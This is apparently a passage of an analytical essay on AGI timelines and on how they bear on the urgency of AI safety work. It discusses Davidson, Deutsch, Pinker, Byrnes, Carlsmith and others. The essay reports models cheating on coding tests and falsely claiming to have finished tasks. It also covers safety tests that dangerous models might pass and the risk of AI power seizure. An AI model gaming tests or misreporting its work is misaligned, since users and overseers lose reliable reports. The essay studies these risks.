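The figures in the lower rows are higher because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were growing quickly, so each year contained more trials than the last. Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. This estimate includes a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. He counts a system as AGI only if it can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and costs no more than a person would.

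Seventy years of failure to build AGI are weaker evidence than they sound. Someone who started with a 1 in 300 chance per year would have lowered it only to 1 in 370 by now. The failures matter a great deal only to someone who was very optimistic in 1956. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. That view is possible, but it needs support other than the field's lack of success.

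In a comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader argues that the idea of a "first trial" has no clear meaning and that the whole method is useless. But Davidson's method requires only a probability distribution over the total time or effort that AGI will take. The imaginary yearly lottery is a convenient way to choose that distribution, even though AI research doesn't work like a lottery. The more serious problem, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the answer depends mainly on the chance of success assigned to the first year, and history provides very little evidence about what that should be.

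Davidson intended his 8% as a starting point, because his imaginary hermit doesn't know what AI can do. We have to account for everything that has happened since 2021 separately. If you think the AI results of the past five years were ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in a world that doesn't, the 8% becomes 47%. People who think AI has learned to do everything except understand concepts would choose a much smaller number than ten.

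In Deutsch's case, adding the imaginary years reduces the chance over the next decade from 12.5% to 2.6%. That is a large change for someone who is sure Deutsch is right, but if his view gets a 20% weight, the total in the illustration falls only from 56% to 54%.

### Where to start the clock

Lindy's law leaves you free to decide what counts as the last comparable idea, and the answer depends heavily on that choice:

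| Last comparable idea | Years since | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 2 | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 53% |
| Popper's first book on scientific discovery (1934) | 92 | 10% |
| Plato's *Theaetetus*, on what knowledge is (about 369 BC) | about 2,400 | 0.4% |

Deutsch could make a good case for 1934, since he thinks Popper's theory is the best account we have of how knowledge grows. The last row is more serious than it looks, because if the missing idea is a definition of understanding, philosophers have been looking for it since long before there were computers.

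The rule also assumes that you apply it at no special moment, but people tend to apply it when a field is in the news, often just after a big advance. In 2018, one year after the transformer, the rule would have given a 50% chance of another idea of that size within a year and an 89% chance by 2026. It did rather badly if you think no such idea has appeared, but fine if you count the switch to training models to reason, in which case you would now have to count from 2024.

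There is no neutral way to choose when the clock starts, but the choice isn't completely arbitrary. The clock should start at the last idea of the kind you think is missing, so you have to say what kind that is. The earlier history of AI supports the more recent dates, because the ideas that turned out to be missing were about search and training. Anyone who starts in 1934 or earlier is assuming the theory-first claim, that the missing idea will be of a different kind this time.

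### Can anyone predict an idea?

Deutsch would reject all of these calculations. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods, because anyone who could work out today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Since knowledge affects history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch extends this to probabilities. He argues that when the future depends on knowledge people have yet to create, we don't know the possible outcomes, let alone how likely they are.

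Popper's argument is very strong against predicting the content of a future idea, but it doesn't obviously rule out predicting when one will arrive. In 1900 nobody could have written down general relativity, but an astronomer could sensibly have bet on whether someone would explain Mercury's orbit by 1920. Similarly, you can expect mathematicians to solve some famous problem in the next decade without knowing how.

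Deutsch's extension is harder to dismiss, because such bets depend on the rate of discovery staying roughly the same, and new knowledge can change that rate. In mathematics, for example, a forecast for 2026 based on how often famous problems were solved in earlier decades would have been badly wrong.

This is a good reason to spread your probability widely and not to take the difference between 53% and 56% seriously, but it isn't a reason to have no probabilities at all. Someone deciding whether to start a 20-year research project on AI, or which subject to study at university, will act as if AGI has some chance of arriving in the meantime, and the choice depends on that chance whether or not they state a number. If Popper's argument shows that nobody can know the missing idea will arrive soon, it also shows that nobody can know it will take a century, and the failed forecast for mathematics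 was much too slow.

### What happens if scaling stalls

Alexander has another argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He thinks that AI companies aren't searching hard for a new paradigm because the present one still works. If it stopped working, there would be "a few months of confusion" while they tried existing proposals. One of these would succeed, and progress would resume where it left off. The best forecast of AI progress would therefore be an extension of the present trend, even if language models never become AGI.

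This argument has some merit, because the companies have changed their training methods before and now have far more money and staff to do it with. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed continual learning as an example. One thought it was the main bottleneck to the biggest effects of AI. Another suspected that the companies have mostly not worked on it because they replace their models every few months, so a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each new version. If that's correct, the companies could make quick progress once they had a commercial reason to try. Others pointed out that some well-funded researchers must already be looking for alternatives.

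However, the earlier changes added to language models rather than replacing them, and replacing a method can take much longer. The market for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, collapsed in the late 1980s. A better proposal already existed, since backpropagation had become popular in 1986, but neural networks needed another quarter of a century of faster computers and larger datasets before they took over. The companies are better placed now because they have the computers, but they also depend on investors. A stall of two years instead of a few months could cost them much of the money they would need for the search.

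Alexander also assumes that everyone would notice the stall. Companies watch test scores and revenue, and both could keep rising for a long time even if the system never learns to create new explanations. A model that does most office work and proves theorems on request would be very profitable, and few customers would complain if it still couldn't tell when a widely accepted theory needed replacing.

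## What follows for the urgency of safety work

People who think AGI needs a new idea often conclude that work on its safety can wait. That follows only if the idea is a long way off, its discovery will leave enough time to prepare, and the systems built in the meantime are harmless enough to leave to ordinary engineering. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander rejects the first of these premises and concludes that needing a new paradigm is no excuse for putting off the risks of AGI to some indefinite future. Critics also dispute the other two premises, and some of them expect AGI to take decades.

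### If an AGI would be a person

Deutsch thinks AGI safety can wait. In the 2023 dialogue with Pinker that Walker hosted, he compared AGI safety researchers to starship safety researchers, who would have to make something safe without knowing what technology it will use. He thinks the safety of present AI is a much more ordinary question, like the safety of driverless cars. Society argues about how much safer than a human driver the cars have to be, and then engineers build them to that standard.

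Deutsch wrote in 2019 that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". In his view, anything that can create explanations is a person, so an AGI would be a person and forcing it to work for us would be slavery. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes from his 2012 essay, he also calls this cruelty to children, because programming an AGI that is already running amounts to educating it. He told Pinker that the most plausible AGI catastrophe is a slave revolt. To prevent one, he would give AGIs full human rights and raise them as members of an open society. He argued that this already works well with children, since at most about one in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

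Pinker replied that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence. A machine that looks for a new cure doesn't have to want freedom unless somebody gives it that desire, so he would build AI as a tool. Deutsch answered that nothing can be both creative and obedient. According to The Decoder, he has since said that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. By that standard, a system that kept a fixed goal would not be an AGI, even if it could design cures and weapons better than any person. But it might still be very dangerous, and giving it rights wouldn't make it safer.

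Deutsch argues in his defence that forcing creativity into a single channel impairs it, so a single-minded machine would get stuck on the first unforeseen difficulty. This is harder to believe now than it was in 2019, because the systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 were trained by reward and got past difficulties that had stopped mathematicians for decades.

The comparison with children also has problems. One in 100 million is about 80 people today, and society can cope with that many dangerous people partly because they are scattered and most of their neighbours are nothing like them. AGIs might be thousands of copies of one program, in which case they would all share its flaws. Deutsch points out that a copy would need its own hardware, so an AGI that copied itself would have to share its possessions with the copy. That would limit the AGI, but not a company that ran thousands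 of copies for paying customers. Children are also born with a capacity for affection and shame, which helps their upbringing to work, and nobody knows whether an AGI would have anything similar.

Some of Deutsch's followers add that a mind that understands the world better would also be morally better, because moral progress comes from better explanations. This is partly true of history, but a mind can understand people well and still harm them, as a good swindler does.

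We can say something about the safety of starships without knowing how their engines will work. At a tenth of the speed of light, every kilogram of the ship would carry about seven times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, so who steered it would matter a great deal. Deutsch himself makes predictions about AGIs, including that they would eventually rebel against slavery, so he can't consistently hold that nothing useful can be known about them in advance.

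Deutsch's ethics also makes some work urgent. He is confident that no present system is a person, because nobody has the theory needed to build one. But if training can produce an ability that nobody understands, a company could create a person by accident and then treat it in the way he condemns. Pinker thinks nobody will ever be able to prove whether such a system feels anything. Anyone who shares Deutsch's ethics but is less sure that building a person requires a theory first should therefore want research now on how to recognise an AI that is a person, and on what to do if we can't tell.

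### Harm from systems that don't understand

Machines can do harm without understanding anything. Deutsch mentions that an early steam locomotive killed a member of parliament. With language models, agreeing on a standard hasn't made the engineering straightforward, though Deutsch's comparison with driverless cars suggests it would. Everybody agrees, for example, that a model shouldn't say it has finished a job when it hasn't, but some models still do.

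*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites figures that the developers of two AI models published in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These cases were deliberately difficult, but customers use the same models for real work. If a model falsely reports that it has repaired a security fault, the customer may lose a lot of money, whether or not the model understood what it was saying.

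Pinker considers safety part of any product's purpose, as brakes are part of a car, so he thinks every AI researcher should be a safety researcher. *Automated AI R and D and AI Alignment* similarly calls alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, a prerequisite for deploying any system. It adds that releasing systems without alignment becomes riskier as they become more capable. The safety work needed to deploy a system is urgent even if AGI is a century away.

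### Less warning instead of more

Steven Byrnes, who argued that language models can't learn continually by imitation, thinks a missing idea makes the situation more dangerous. He expects superintelligence to come from a new paradigm that works more like the human brain. In 2025 he guessed that once such a system did anything that looked like a step towards AGI, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most a year's work for thirty researchers. He expects the new paradigm to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most.

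Byrnes's first reason is that the core of intelligence may be fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, looks to him like one learning algorithm repeated many times with small variations. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one brain design. Because Byrnes counts the whole genome, his argument avoids the problem with Deutsch's comparison of people and chimpanzees.

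He also thinks a system of this kind would be useless for most jobs until late in its development. Language models became useful early because they could copy what people had written, but a system that has to work things out for itself would first have to master language and much else. By then it would be able to work out the rest. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, needed little further training to go from the level of a skilled person to far beyond any person.

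Byrnes expects the new method to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card even for training. Tens of thousands of groups could then build it, and governments monitoring big data centres might never notice. Developers might reach superintelligence during testing, before releasing a product. Byrnes therefore wants people to work out how to control such systems while the method still looks like a curiosity. He expects the method to arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says nobody really knows.

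Readers raised several objections:

- The brain isn't simple. One reader found it incoherent to argue for a simple core by pointing to something messier than a language model.
- The missing part may be small. Another suggested that the cortex does much the same job as a transformer, and that what language models lack corresponds to other parts of the brain. AGI would then be a language model with some additions, and people would see it coming.
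- One graphics card isn't enough. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each needs one byte of memory, it would take roughly 3,000 of the largest gaming cards to hold them all. (Nobody knows how much memory a connection is really worth.)
- Progress could still be gradual. Developers could use speed, size and copying to make up for a weak early version, which would then earn money and attract attention well before it reached human level.

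Byrnes anticipated the last objection. He replied that progress is gradual only if something holds a system back, and that he couldn't think of anything that would let a system become impressive but keep it from superintelligence for long. This argument isn't very convincing, because engineers often discover an obstacle only when they reach it. Getting from the transformer paper to ChatGPT took five years and a great deal of work, and nobody could have listed all of that work in 2017.

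Another reader was relieved that language models might stall, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm. The reply was that experiments have only recently become affordable. By one rough estimate, running as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 by 2030, so small groups will be able to test many more ideas at that scale.

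Byrnes compared the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might be short and elegant but very hard to find. About a year and a half later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis while working with Anthropic's internal Claude models. That counts against Byrnes's prediction that such models will never be much more than a convenience for researchers, like a search engine. It also makes his scenario somewhat more urgent, since the models may help someone find the new paradigm.

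His estimate of 30 person-years is too speculative to plan around, but the direction of his argument is right. With language models, researchers can measure each generation and get some idea of what the next will do. If AGI depends on a new idea, progress towards it may be invisible. Deutsch's view has the same implication, because he thinks we can learn nothing about AGI from progress on today's systems. In 1937, nobody could have foreseen the atomic bomb by measuring existing explosives. People who believe in a conceptual bottleneck can expect a longer wait, but they shouldn't count on much warning before AGI arrives.

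### Work that takes decades

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT, 2023) estimated a 3–10% chance that AGI would arrive in the next 10 to 15 years and put his median at around 2075, though he stressed that these numbers were very rough. He concluded that more people should work on projects that would pay off in 20 or 50 years.

Part of his reasoning is that he expects everyone to die if AGI comes within five years, because nobody will have solved alignment by then. People who can't help that quickly would therefore do better to work on slower projects than to worry about that scenario.

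He also has an argument about funding that doesn't depend on his own forecast. Suppose every funder correctly believes 60% of the money should go to projects that help soon and 40% to projects that help later. If each funds only the projects at the top of its list, the fast projects will get everything. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects, and funders see no good ones to fund. So each funder has to look at what the others are funding before deciding where its next dollar should go.

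Benson-Tilsen names two neglected kinds of work. The first is human intelligence enhancement, in the hope that smarter people could solve an alignment problem that is too hard for us. If solving alignment requires such people, he argues, having them a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. The work could easily take decades, since any method that acts before birth requires waiting for the children to grow up.

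Benson-Tilsen calls the second "confrontation-worthy empathy", which means understanding an AI developer so deeply that you can tell them their success would kill everyone and they can take it in. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who talks like that has already failed to understand how their listener communicates. He added that machine learning researchers find it jarring when someone makes very confident claims about their field that they strongly disagree with. Benson-Tilsen answered that you should first make clear that this is your own view and that you don't expect the other person to share it already. That seems sensible, but progress at this skill seems hard to measure, which makes work on it difficult to fund.

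He would think AGI was much closer if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and about as often. The mathematics of 2026 falls short of that, so he could reasonably shorten his timeline without giving up his view.

### Safety research that nobody can check

Some safety research may also take a long time because it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In the easiest kind to check, which he calls "number-go-up", researchers only have to see whether a score improved, as in much of the work on making AI more capable. In normal science, they can test a hypothesis by experiment or check a proof. In what he calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs help much, so people have to rely on reasoning. His examples include philosophy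 and predicting the long-term future, where agreement is rare and progress is hard to demonstrate.

Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" when experiments can't test it, regardless of how original the thinking is. Relativity doesn't count, since experiments could test it. Any new idea that AGI may require probably doesn't count either. Finding it might take a genius, but once somebody had it, they could build the system and see what it could do. Part of safety research does count, because nobody can safely give a superintelligent system the chance to seize power to find out whether it would.

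Safety research could fall behind capability research as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose that 90% of capability work is easy to check but only half of safety work is, and that AI makes the easily checked work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Capability research would then go about 5.3 times as fast, and safety research only about 1.8 times. The proportions are invented, but the direction fits what researchers have measured. Models do well on experiments with a score, whereas the best model that Baig and colleagues tested agreed with experienced researchers' judgements of safety proposals only 60% of the time.

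Carlsmith still thinks there is "a real shot" at automating safety research. Much of it is normal science, such as testing whether a method detects deception in a model built to deceive. AI could do a huge amount of this work, including research on how to check the harder kind of safety research. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating AI's research in other fields, because there is money in it.

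In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader questioned how far experiments can take you without conceptual judgement. The reader had found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb their chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Both results were reproducible, so repeating the measurements wouldn't have resolved the conflict. The reader suggested that one of them had actually measured how fast the chemical left the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replied that once somebody has suggested this, an experiment can test it. The reader accepted that you can usually verify an AI's claim that a paper has missed something, but said you can't verify its claim that nothing is missing. Safety researchers usually need the second kind of claim.

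Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could go wrong even if the AI is not deliberately deceiving anyone. They imagine a series of AI systems, each helping to judge whether the next is safe. People train these systems partly by rewarding work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. Some may be errors that no person would think to look for. For instance, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

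Combining the results of safety tests is also hard. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of passing any one test. If ten tests are independent, it will pass them all about once in 1,000 times. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every dangerous model passes if that assumption is false, the chance of passing them all is about one in ten. Treating the tests as independent would understate this chance by a factor of about 100, even if every test had been carried out correctly.

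Physicists stopped believing in the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, because experiments kept contradicting it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, since the first clear sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.

If AGI needs an idea that machines are bad at finding, capability research will slow down too, and people will have longer to work on safety questions whose answers nobody can check. This is probably the most hopeful consequence of a conceptual bottleneck. But the extra time only helps if people start before the idea is found. Byrnes argues that they can't leave the work to AI systems built on that idea, because by the time those systems were good enough to do safety research, it would be much easier for them to finish inventing superintelligence.

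### Dividing a budget

How much should a forecast change what people do? Imagine a fund that has $100 million a year for safety work and four assumptions:

1. AGI will arrive eventually, with probability $p$ of arriving within ten years.
2. Near-term work helps only if AGI arrives within ten years, and long-term work helps only if it arrives later.
3. Each doubling of spending on either kind of work reduces the chance of disaster by the same amount, in the case that the work is meant for.
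4. A disaster would be equally bad in both cases.

If the fund spends $x$ million on near-term work, the expected benefit is proportional to

$$p\ln x+(1-p)\ln(100-x),$$

which is greatest when $x=100p$. At a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, each kind of work gets $50 million. At 10%, near-term work gets $10 million and long-term work gets $90 million.

Both probabilities, 50% and 10%, have supporters. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gives a 50% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. The upper end of Benson-Tilsen's range for 10 to 15 years is 10%.

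The answer changes a lot if the two kinds of work aren't equally valuable today:

| Assumption | Near-term share at 50% | Near-term share at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds are equally valuable | 50% | 10% |
| Long-term spending is worth half as much now, because later budgets can do some of it | 67% | 18% |
| Near-term work is a tenth as effective, because the problem is too hard to solve in time | 9% | 1% |

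The last row is close to Benson-Tilsen's view. There, someone who thinks AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving within ten years should still spend nearly all the money on slow projects. The right split therefore depends as much on what near-term work can achieve as on when AGI arrives. The table leaves out work that helps whether AGI arrives soon or late, such as finding out how to tell whether a model is lying. That work deserves more money than it would get from either half of the budget.

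None of this determines how much the fund should spend in total. If the fund keeps spending until another dollar would do more good elsewhere, then under the middle row's assumptions it would spend $75 million a year at a 50% chance and $55 million at a 10% chance, only about a quarter less. Near-term spending would fall from $50 million to $10 million, while long-term spending would rise from $25 million to $45 million.

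Deutsch objects to this kind of reasoning. He told Pinker that once you admit even a one-in-a-million chance of doom, someone will say that the end of civilisation is infinitely bad and that you must therefore do whatever they want. That is a good reason not to treat the stakes as infinite, but the fund doesn't do so. It compares safety work with other ways of spending the money, and it would spend less on safety if the other uses became more valuable.
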